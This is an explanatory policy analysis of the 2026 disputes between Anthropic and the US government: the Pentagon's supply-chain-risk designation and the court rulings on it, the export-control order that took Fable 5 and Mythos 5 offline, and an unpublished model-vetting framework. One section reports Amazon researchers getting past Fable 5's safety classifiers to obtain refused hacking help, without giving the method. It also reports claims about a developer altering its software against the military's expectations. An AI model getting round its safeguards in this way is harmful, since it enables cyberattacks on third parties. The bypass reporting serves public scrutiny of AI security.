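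The designation also failed under the 2010 law. A company that openly enforces its contract terms in good faith is not an adversary plotting sabotage. Nothing in the record showed which milder measures the Pentagon had considered, and the law did not authorize Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic. However, Anthropic lost its separate claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers.

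### The D.C. Circuit's ruling: motive doesn't matter

On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1, in case No. 26-1049. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion and Judge Neomi Rao joined it. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the case turned on the word "manipulate". Anthropic argued that the words around it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", showed that Congress meant hostile acts. Katsas held that manipulating a product does not require a bad motive. The majority found that Anthropic manipulates how Claude works by training it to refuse some tasks, and that this was enough even though the judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions".

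This reading is sensible. A system that fails in combat because of its designer's moral objections leaves soldiers no better off than one sabotaged by an enemy. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon's 'supply chain risk' designation* reports that a government lawyer, Eric Hamilton, had described a similar fear to a court. He said that instead of just raising concerns, Anthropic might change the software so that it did not do what the military expected. Congress also replaced "adversary" with "any person" in 2018, presumably to change the meaning.

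Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the items before it, so "otherwise manipulate" should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. She warned that under the majority's reading the government could designate any contractor that enforces a restriction officials dislike, even a lawful one applied in good faith. The National Law Review gives more everyday examples. A software firm that can cut off a customer for not paying could "deny" the government access, and one that sends out updates could "manipulate" its product. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which had supported Anthropic in court, also found the decision troubling for contractors in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026).

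Henderson seems to have the better argument. If every design choice that limits a product counts as manipulation, "maliciously" adds very little to the definition. The Pentagon still has to show that an exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder would do, but the majority applied those conditions leniently. It allowed Hegseth to make a "clean break" because reviewing Claude's uses system by system would be slow, expensive and uncertain, which is true of almost any widely used software.

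The majority also rejected the constitutional claims. It reasoned that the Pentagon had needed to act fast, so a chance to object afterwards was enough. It found no link between Anthropic's advocacy and its exclusion, because the Pentagon had tolerated years of that advocacy and kept negotiating after Anthropic published articles calling for limits on AI. In the majority's view, the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused the clause.

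### Where the rulings conflict

The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The statement applies to the meaning of the two laws, but not to the constitutional questions.

| Issue | Judge Lin | D.C. Circuit majority | Conflict? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can be a supply chain risk | An adversary with hostile intent (2010 law) | Any person who manipulates a product, whatever the motive (2018 law) | No, because the laws differ |
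| How far the exclusion reaches | No ban across the whole government or on contractors' unrelated business | The Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it | No, because officials can obey both |
| Why the Pentagon acted | Anthropic criticised the government in public | Anthropic refused the "all lawful uses" clause | Yes |
| When Anthropic should have had a hearing | Beforehand, since there was no emergency | Afterwards, since the matter was urgent | Yes |
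| Milder measures | The Pentagon showed no sign of considering any | A clean break was reasonable | Largely, though under different laws |

The courts drew opposite conclusions about motive from the same history. Lin reasoned that the restrictions could not explain the punishment because the Pentagon had long tolerated them, while the majority reasoned that the advocacy could not explain it because the Pentagon had long tolerated that too. In February Anthropic both refused a direct demand and publicised its refusal, so it is impossible to tell from the timing alone which mattered more.

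Officials' statements, particularly Michael's complaint about the press, support Lin's view. But the timing and content of Hegseth's threats support the majority. He made them on 24 February, two days before Amodei publicly refused, and tied them to the clause. Amodei had already published an essay and given an interview on the subject, so speech may have played a part. On this evidence, the episode looks at least as much like an attempt to force Anthropic to sign a contract as like retaliation for criticism. The First Amendment protects the criticism much more clearly than it protects the refusal to sign.

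The practical result is a partial ban. Civilian agencies may buy Claude, and defence contractors may use it for unrelated business but not in their work for the Pentagon. It is unclear whether some uses, such as in a contractor's accounting software, count as part of performing a defence contract. The National Law Review expects some contractors to drop Anthropic altogether to be safe, which would bring back some of the boycott that Lin struck down.

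On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians support the petition (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). The government opposed it on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no broadly significant legal question (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026), although the ruling could apply to most software. Morse argues that the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive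 Panels Before*, 2026).

The full court had apparently not decided by early December, and neither side had gone to the Supreme Court. Lin's permanent injunction in San Francisco remains in place alongside the Washington ruling, and the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* advises contractors to treat the ban under the 2018 law as active in the meantime.

### What OpenAI and other suppliers accepted

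At the February meeting, Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other vendors that had never raised Anthropic's concerns. OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. On 8 July, OpenAI published a statement on its national-security work, which Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) quotes. The company says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons systems, and "high-stakes automated decisions".

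On paper, OpenAI's limits cover both of Anthropic's restrictions and add another. They seem to conflict with the Pentagon's position that no supplier may restrict lawful use. The contracts may contain the "all lawful uses" clause, with limits that only repeat what officials already consider unlawful, in which case the Pentagon conceded nothing. Or the limits may be real, but the Pentagon decides what counts as mass surveillance. OpenAI's statement gives this some support, since it describes companies as helping to inform such decisions, "not make them alone". A third possibility, and the most helpful to Anthropic, is that the Pentagon could accept the limits and objected to the company.

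In a message to staff that later leaked, Amodei called the "safety layer" in OpenAI's deal "safety theater". He had just lost the business to OpenAI, so he was hardly a neutral judge. But his complaint does point to what matters in such a contract, which is whether anyone outside the Pentagon can interpret the limits or detect violations. OpenAI's list of forbidden uses doesn't establish whether anyone can do either.

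Hegseth's January instruction sets the default terms for other AI suppliers. A company that signs the standard clause without adding terms has no say over lawful uses of its model, on classified networks or elsewhere. Smaller suppliers are unlikely to negotiate an exception after seeing what happened to Anthropic.

### Who should decide what the military does

The first argument for the government is that it answers to voters, who can remove a president but not Anthropic's directors. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump, Thayer (2026) accepts in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. He objects to a vital supplier staying in the military's systems while keeping control over which lawful uses it allows, because commanders can't plan around that uncertainty.

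Amodei agreed that the government makes military decisions, so the disagreement is narrower than Hegseth's talk of a "veto" suggests. Anthropic's terms barred the Pentagon from using Claude for autonomous weapons, but the Pentagon could still build them without Claude, and by Hegseth's own account it had plenty of alternatives. Such a restriction would become something like a veto if it came from a developer whose model nobody could match, or if all the leading developers imposed it. Only three companies have a clear lead, so this could happen, and the democratic argument would then be much stronger than it was in February.

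An "all lawful uses" clause transfers power from the company to the executive branch more than to voters. The clause looks more democratic than a company's terms because elected legislators write the law, but Congress has not settled how surveillance law should treat a model that can connect millions of records. Until it does, executive officials decide for themselves what is lawful, often in secret.

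Both sides accept that the Pentagon may stop buying from a supplier whose terms it dislikes. It is also fairly natural for the Pentagon to keep Claude out of contractors' defence work, because a military that does not trust a model in its own weapons software will not want a contractor to install it there. Trump and Hegseth went well beyond this by barring Anthropic from agencies with no military role and trying to cut its commercial ties with every defence contractor. The Treasury, the Department of Veterans Affairs and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission all acted within days. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic in alarm, and the company feared losing billions of dollars in revenue in 2026. These measures did little to protect military systems, but they made it very expensive for a company to refuse the Pentagon's terms.

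The D.C. Circuit majority doubted that the label had done much harm, since Anthropic's reported valuation had passed $900 billion. But Lin had suspended the broadest measures after four weeks, so her order may partly explain the company's later growth. A smaller supplier might not have survived those four weeks. Trade associations told Lin that their members feared similar treatment.

The Pentagon's decision process was also poor. Its rules require the under secretary for intelligence to provide a risk assessment before a designation under the 2010 law. The only analysis in the record came from Michael, who had spent three months negotiating the contract. He had an institutional conflict of interest, because finding Anthropic dangerous would punish it for rejecting his terms. Hegseth, who made the final decision, had set the deadline. An assessor outside the negotiation might also have asked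 why the Pentagon could keep using Anthropic for another six months if the company was too dangerous to remain a supplier.

Michael still defends the designation. On CNBC on 20 November, the day after Anthropic's shares began trading, he said the company was "definitely" a supply chain risk and complained that its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker. But RedState, which is generally sympathetic to the administration, reports that Anthropic permits weapons development, and Lin found that only two restrictions remained in dispute. Michael may be reading the ban on autonomous weapons broadly. If so, the two sides might still settle part of the argument by agreeing on what that ban covers.

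### What remains if contracts carry no limits

Contract limits were never a strong check on the military. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, so it would not have known of a breach unless someone told it. In Bovens's terms, it lacked the facts that a forum needs to pass judgement. The clause probably mattered most inside the Pentagon, where a lawyer could cite it and an official who wanted to break it would have had to ask permission or hide the breach. A company can also bargain away its limits, as Anthropic did with most of its own during the talks.

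Training a model to refuse is a stronger check because it works even when nobody outside is watching, but the D.C. Circuit classified such training as manipulation. As long as that ruling stands, the Pentagon can more easily call a developer's safeguard a supply chain risk when the safeguard is more effective.

Without supplier limits, most of the remaining checks belong to the government. The Pentagon tests each model before using it, but those tests check whether the model works, and a surveillance system that works can still be abused. Courts can stop illegal surveillance, but usually only if someone discovers it and sues. Congress has the broadest powers. Hegseth sent its committees the required letters about Anthropic's designation, but they did not describe any less drastic option he had considered.

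Congress has shown some signs of becoming more active. A Senate bill would address incident reporting by large AI suppliers to the Pentagon, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. OpenAI says it supports legislation on the highest-risk military uses. But an executive order now requires contractors to tell the White House about requests they receive from Congress, according to the newsletter Banner and Backbone's *This Week in Palantalk*. Contractors may be less candid with legislators if they know their largest customer is watching.

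Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons would be better in a statute than in a contract. Elected legislators would set them, every supplier would work under the same rules, and no company would have to risk its business to defend them. The Pentagon would also know before an operation what it could do, which would address Thayer's complaint about uncertainty. The law would still need an inspector who can see how the military uses the models, since the developers can't. Claude Gov already records risk scores for users' prompts. Anthropic can't see those scores, but Congress could give access to an inspector with the right clearance.

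## The June 2026 order that took two Anthropic models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut both models down for everyone that evening. The department used export controls, which require a company to get a government licence before providing goods, software or technology to foreign countries or foreign persons. No administration had used them to restrict access to an AI model before. The order lasted 18 days and ended with a private agreement before any court ruled on it.

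On 9 June, Anthropic released the same underlying model in two forms, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against being used for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organisations that use it to defend their software.

### From a phone call to a shutdown

Officials already distrusted Anthropic's handling of Mythos before Fable came out. That spring the company had given them a list of 111 organisations, many of them abroad, that it wanted to give access to Mythos. The administration approved the list, and Anthropic later added about 50 more names. One was a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China, according to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), which draws partly on the Washington Post. Anthropic cut off the company's access. In Axios'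 *They screwed us* (2026), the White House says the administration threatened export controls over the matter, while a source close to Anthropic says no threat was needed. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency controls before Fable's launch.

Amazon researchers found a way past Fable 5's safeguards that let them use the model for cybersecurity tasks it should have refused. They promptly told Anthropic. On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

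This version comes from people familiar with Amazon, and it makes the disclosure sound almost accidental. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes a more deliberate disclosure, in which Amazon called officials on Thursday night to share a report. At least five other companies, which Axios does not name, also called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

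An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours on Friday 12 June, starting early in the day, trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down because of a "national security threat", with no further details. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, acting on President Trump's instructions, then phoned Amodei to warn him that a letter was coming.

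The letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. It required Anthropic to get a licence before any foreign person, anywhere, could use either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed. Both models were offline by about 10 p.m.

Amodei called Lutnick back that night after realising that the letter effectively meant a complete shutdown. Lutnick replied that this was the goal, according to Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026). If so, the department used a rule about foreigners to take a product away from Americans too, as Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* had suggested.

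### Last resort or overreaction

David Sacks, who had recently left his post as the White House's AI czar, made the best case for the order. In a post quoted in *Export Control for Fable and Mythos* (mjtsai, 2026), he wrote that Fable was Mythos with guardrails, so anyone who got past the guardrails would have Mythos. Anthropic itself had promoted the idea that Mythos was dangerous. On this view, it hardly matters what the first people to get past the guardrails found, because the next people might find something worse.

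Officials also say they tried persuasion first. One told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. Sacks said Anthropic had refused to repair the flaw or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that the company initially dismissed the finding as "not a real issue".

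Anthropic denies that it refused to fix anything. It says the government explicitly approved Fable's release after officials and outside testers had spent weeks trying to break its safeguards. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, published on the night of the shutdown, Anthropic complained that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. No tester had found a universal bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Anthropic also argued that no developer can prevent every bypass, so the same standard would stop almost all new releases.

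Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives more detail. Anthropic's safeguards include classifiers, small AI systems that monitor a conversation and block harmful requests. The company had set them to block many harmless requests too, as a safety margin. A bypass can therefore let through only harmless requests, and the company says Amazon's did so. In Anthropic's tests, less capable models such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7 could do everything Fable had done in Amazon's report.

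The two accounts of Friday's talks conflict less than they seem to. More than four hours passed between the 1 p.m. call and the letter, so officials could have pleaded "for hours" even if the talks began when Anthropic's source says they did. Whether the company refused probably depends on what officials asked for. Anthropic could have been willing to repair the flaw but not to withdraw the model in the meantime.

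Many security specialists took Anthropic's side. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, organised an open letter to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, titled "On Transparent AI Cyber Protections". It had over 40 signatures on the evening of 14 June and nearly 150 two days later. The signers argued that other leading models had the same weakness and that the order hurt defenders more than attackers, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). Stamos told Axios, in *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), that the government had set a precedent against using American models for defensive research.

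Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and signed the letter, had read Amazon's report and thought the government's response was far out of proportion to it. Anthropic had given her the report, presumably expecting a sympathetic reading. But Andrew Morris, who founded another security firm, also told the Wall Street Journal that the information Fable gave was a long way from dangerous. A US official says the government ran its own tests, but it has published no results, so the public evidence on severity favours Anthropic.

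Even so, officials may not have been wrong to act. On the Friday afternoon they could not know how much further the bypass might go, and stopping a model for a few days to find out would have been defensible. Loveless makes roughly this case as an export lawyer in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, arguing that officials should stop the possible export first and judge the technical merits later.

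It is harder to explain why the order covered Mythos 5. Amazon had got past safeguards on Fable that Mythos 5 never fully had, and only organisations that Anthropic had selected could use Mythos 5. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* reports that Lutnick wrote in his letter that he feared military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models. That fear fits the quarrel over the Korean company better than it fits Amazon's finding. The order seems to have dealt with both grievances.

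Some observers suspected the order was revenge, because Anthropic was still fighting the Pentagon over being designated a supply chain risk. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. Judge Lin later found that the government had wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic" in the Pentagon dispute (Huamani, 2026, *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'*). But the White House says the two disputes are unrelated, and Bessent, who took Amazon's call, had helped repair relations with Anthropic that spring. Officials also had a reason to leave other developers alone, because no other model had reached Mythos's level. This makes sense if they were worried about the underlying ability, though they published no measure of it.

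There is better evidence that officials were irritated with Anthropic than that they wanted revenge. One official told Axios that colleagues who had given the company a second chance now felt "screwed". A source familiar with the administration's thinking suggested that if Anthropic could not make its models impossible to bypass, an "attitude fix" might do, so that "everyone feels safe, secure and happy", a standard no company can plan a product launch around.

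### Amazon's competing interests

Amazon had several interests in what happened to Fable. It had invested $13 billion in Anthropic since 2023 and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire. It supplies Anthropic with computing power and offers Anthropic's models to its cloud customers. It was one of the first organisations to receive Mythos, and it also develops its own AI models.

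As an investor, Amazon stood to lose from a shutdown while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, which makes its warning more believable. But as a cloud host, it might have shared the blame for an attack, and as a developer, it could gain from a rival's absence. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including those from other companies, which one would not expect from someone trying to single out a rival. Herrera and Nolan could not establish whether Jassy expected export controls to follow.

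Amazon has explained very little. Its spokesperson said governments often ask for its advice on security risks and that it keeps those discussions private. But according to people familiar with Amazon, Jassy raised the subject himself.

The conflict of interest would matter even if everything in Amazon's report was right, because a company chooses which models to test, how hard to test them and whom to tell. Many security experts think that someone can get past the safeguards of any current model, so a week spent testing another company's model might well have produced a similar report. If the government acts on whatever reports it receives, the developer whose rivals test its models most will face the most orders.

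How the finding reached the government also mattered. Axios pointed out that Bessent does not oversee AI testing, which is CAISI's work. But Jassy could reach a cabinet member directly, and a university researcher with the same finding probably could not. Anthropic had to answer an allegation that the government had described to it only verbally.

Officials learned of the bypass from a company with a financial stake on both sides of the question, less than a day before they demanded a shutdown, which left little time to check anything. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls it the definition of capture when unvalidated corporate claims dictate public outcomes. He is right that officials depended on the company, but "capture" goes too far, since the government says it ran its own tests and the order hardly served the AI industry.

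Amazon later helped Anthropic and the government review its report. It then joined Anthropic, Microsoft, Google and others in drafting a common scale for judging how serious a bypass is. The draft has four criteria: how much the bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone can turn it into a real attack, and how easily others can discover it. On Anthropic's account, the June bypass would have scored low on at least the first criterion. Such a scale could stop officials from treating every bypass as an emergency, but the companies writing it have an interest in low scores for bypasses of their own products.

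### Whether using a model counts as an export

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security decides which goods, software and technology need an export licence. It usually does this through published rules and lists, but it can also tell a single company by private letter that a particular item now needs a licence. Such a letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. The bureau had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China before it wrote to Anthropic.

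The *deemed export* rule applies the same controls inside the United States. If an engineer in Texas gives controlled source code to a Canadian colleague, the law treats this as an export to Canada, unless the colleague is a lawful permanent resident. An employer can comply because it knows whom it employs, but a cloud service generally has only a user's email address and internet connection to go by. The R Street Institute points out that users can easily disguise their location. The order also would not have stopped an American from passing Fable's answers to a foreigner.

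Lutnick relied on a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power. Lutnick also cited a regulation on military intelligence users from certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this regulation is an odd basis for restricting every foreign national, particularly because Lutnick did not identify any military intelligence use for the models.

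Neither provision specifies what Anthropic exports, if anything, when someone in Toronto types a question and Fable answers from a server in the United States. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein considers whether the export might be the model's weights, its outputs or access to the running model.

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up a model, and anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run a copy. Giving the weights to a foreigner is the clearest case of an export. But customers never receive them, so this argument would apply only to Anthropic's own foreign staff, including some of the people the company might have needed to repair the safeguards.

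The outputs do reach the user. Export rules define technology as information necessary for developing or using a controlled item, and some controlled items are tools for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such a tool might therefore count as an export. This is probably the government's best argument, but it supports a much narrower order than Lutnick's, which restricted the models themselves and therefore their harmless answers too.

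To justify the whole order, the department would have to show that access alone is an export. The Harvard Law Review essay gives several reasons to doubt this. The bureau explained in 2016 that potential access to technology does not release it, because the technology has not yet been revealed to anyone. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. Fable users see the model's answers but not its weights, architecture or source code.

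The government could reply that people can extract a model's abilities through its answers. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic can't easily dismiss this danger, since it has accused Alibaba of doing this with almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts. The Harvard essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can laboriously work back from object code to source code, yet the deemed export rule expressly excludes object code. The comparison is imperfect because distillation has become common, but it suggests that the possibility of copying something is not enough to trigger the present rules.

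In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely. The bill is also evidence of a gap in existing law, though not proof, because legislators sometimes pass a bill to confirm what they think the law already covers. The Trump administration had meanwhile rescinded a Biden-era rule that put model weights on the control list. That rule would have given the department a firmer basis for controlling the weights, but not for controlling ordinary use.

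One argument against the order looks weaker. The Harvard essay suggests that Anthropic might have used an exception for software that is already widely available, but the hundreds of millions of people with access to the service did not have the model itself. It is hard to argue that access counts as publishing a model if it does not count as releasing one.

Rozenshtein called the legal framework "facially plausible", while the Harvard essay concludes that the order's basis was novel and uncertain. They differ partly because Rozenshtein wrote before Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June. He too thought it far from clear that remote use is an export. Based on the text of the rules, the department would probably have lost the argument about access. But judges often defer to the executive on national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in the Pentagon case.

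On 23 June a customer, Legion LegalTech, brought the first lawsuit over the order, suing the government in federal court in Washington. Anthropic had sued over the Pentagon's measures in March, but this time it negotiated. Legion is an American company that makes tools for lawyers. Its product relied on Fable 5, and some of its software developers were Canadians working from Canada. Business Standard's *AI startup sues US over export curbs on Anthropic's advanced models* reports that Legion described the harm as "immediate, irreparable and existential". The company claimed a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), and argued that the order went beyond the export statute. It also argued that Fable and its answers were informational materials, which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects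 from some restrictions.

Legion dropped the case after the government withdrew the order, Sawicki (2026) reported on 7 July in *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*. No judge decided whether using a hosted model is an export, so the department can make the same claim again. An order that lasts less than three weeks is likely to end before a court can finish reviewing it. Legion's chief executive, Arthur Rothrock, had sued partly because he feared the government would do the same to another company, such as OpenAI.

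### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff reached Washington by Sunday 14 June and met Commerce Department officials the next day. The talks had stalled by Tuesday but later resumed. Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but interrupts more harmless programming work. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the National Security Agency had rejected earlier changes as inadequate.

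The policy writer Dean Ball described CAISI's role differently. The blogger thezvi, in *The Once And Future Fable #5*, quotes his claim that the centre was under a stop-work order for most of this period. Ball may have meant the June pause in its public reports, which reportedly allowed testing to continue. The same post relays a report that Fable's return also needed approval from the Pentagon, which Anthropic was suing.

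On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, in a letter quoted in the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block* (2026). Over 100 American companies and government agencies regained access, along with Anthropic's employees. Since the government could name safe users after two weeks, it could perhaps have exempted some of them at the start.

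Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, including the part about deemed exports, according to Cyber Security News (2026). Fable 5 returned to the public on 1 July. The order lasted 18 days, and the public went without Fable 5 for 19. Axios reported 20 days, apparently counting both the first day and the last.

In his final letter, as the Atlantic Council describes it, Lutnick recorded that Anthropic had agreed to look actively for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 would remain limited to approved US organisations. Anthropic published its own, longer list of commitments:

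- It will give government testers earlier access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from its staff.
- It will quickly tell officials about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse, and let them test the repairs.
- It will provide computing power and dedicated teams for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and its competitors on a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing.

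Anthropic presented these partly as a continuation of nearly two years of cooperation, and a careful developer might do some of them anyway. But the company was not negotiating freely, because it had just lost its best product and Lutnick could send another letter as quickly as the first. Anthropic has said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a statute with a fair and transparent process, but it accepted a private agreement that no outsider can fully check. Lutnick told the public that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026), without giving criteria that another developer could follow.

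The agreement's most revealing term is the restriction on Mythos 5, which let the government influence which American organisations got the model even after the licence requirement had ended. The export rules had not given it that power, because export law is about foreigners.

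## The unpublished framework for releasing new models in the United States

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026, ten days before his administration forced Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline. The order invites developers to show the government the models that are best at hacking before release and to choose the first users together with officials. The order makes participation voluntary. Officials finished the detailed terms, known as the voluntary framework, by 1 August but did not publish them. Critics argue that the framework, combined with the threat of another export order, amounts to a licensing system that Congress never approved.

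### What section 3 provides

Section 3, which the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) prints in full, is the part that matters for developers. It assigned the work to the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which defends civilian government networks. They had 60 days and had to consult several White House officials and NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

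Clause (a) orders a classified benchmarking process, meaning secret tests of how well a model can hack. A model that scores above a set threshold is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, none of them from the Commerce Department. That phrase could refer to setting the threshold or to judging individual models, but the director presumably does both, since the order names nobody else to judge the models. Only hacking ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at hacking would not be covered.

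Under the framework described in clause (b), a developer can ask whether a model it is still building is covered. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days, with protection for its trade secrets, and work with officials to select the "trusted partners" that receive the model early.

The 30 days run only until the planned release to trusted partners, not to the public. The order sets no limit on how long the partners then have the model to themselves, so a developer could follow the order exactly and still wait several months to sell its product.

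Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This leaves intact any power officials already have under other laws, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing. Section 5 confirms this by preserving every department's existing legal authority, including the Commerce Department's authority to control exports. It also makes the order unenforceable in court, so a developer could not sue under it if a 30-day review took 60 days.

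The framework also has gaps. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that developers might decline to take part, the criteria might be too narrow, or the review too short to find the risks. The America First Policy Institute supports the order but sees a loophole for the most capable models, which only the developers' own staff can use. The government's 30 days are tied to a planned release, and a developer may not plan to release these models.

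### How 90 days became 30

The administration had planned to sign a stricter version on 21 May. A leaked draft quoted by PPC Land gave the government up to 90 days with a model before the trusted partners received it. Some companies preferred 14 days, according to Gold and Holmes (2026), in *White House postpones executive order on AI*. A former official who had seen the draft told CyberScoop that it reflected agencies' feeling that they were now ready to examine a model themselves, after earlier government tests that had involved "a lot of hand holding" by the companies (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*).

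Trump called off the signing hours beforehand, saying the order "gets in the way" and could have been a "blocker" in the race with China. Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* relays press reports that David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, phoned him that morning. The night before, Sacks had begun to worry that a later government could make the voluntary review compulsory. The Washington Post reported that Elon Musk and Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg had also lobbied the president, but Musk and Meta both said the conversations took place only after Trump had decided.

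The final order cut the government's time to 30 days, roughly a compromise between the draft and what the companies wanted. Sacks now praised the order and, in a post quoted in NewsBusters' *Sacks Sets Record Straight* (2026), dismissed fears of an "FDA for AI", a reference to the agency that approves new drugs, saying that the order expressly forbids new licensing. Clause (c) only declines to authorise new licensing, which is not quite a ban. The May draft contained a similar disclaimer, but it evidently did not reassure Sacks at the time.

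*New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that the administration still had little desire to regulate AI. This was a fair reading of the executive order, but the Commerce Department's order against Anthropic made it look out of date only ten days later.

### GPT-5.6 and the finished framework

OpenAI had planned to open its GPT-5.6 models to everyone on 26 June. Instead it announced a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners, which it said was at the government's request. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said OpenAI was working with officials to reach general availability as fast as possible. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress quotes all three statements and regards the administration's decision as the moment when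 government approval became formal practice.

The deadline for designing the framework was still five weeks away, so officials were asking OpenAI to follow a procedure that did not yet formally exist. Fable 5 was still offline, and Anthropic still faced the threat of criminal penalties. OpenAI did not mention any such threat against itself. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) describes the first users as "vetted by the federal government", but OpenAI said only that their participation had "been shared with the government", which could mean that officials approved the list or merely received it.

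The White House announced in early August that it had finished the framework on time. According to Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, it would not disclose the contents, who had seen them or when companies would start to use them. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Axios, reported in *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja* that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. But people familiar with the plans told Semafor that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a White House briefing on 4 August (*White House silent on public release of its AI framework*). Both reports can be right if officials changed the draft or held back the final version.

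An official told Axios that just because something is unclassified does not mean the White House will publish it. This is an important admission. The order requires secrecy for the hacking tests, but the official was defending the secrecy of a document that, by implication, was not classified. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, listed what outsiders did not know, including which models it covers and who has access to it. (Adam Conner also wrote the Center for American Progress article, so the two are not independent critics.)

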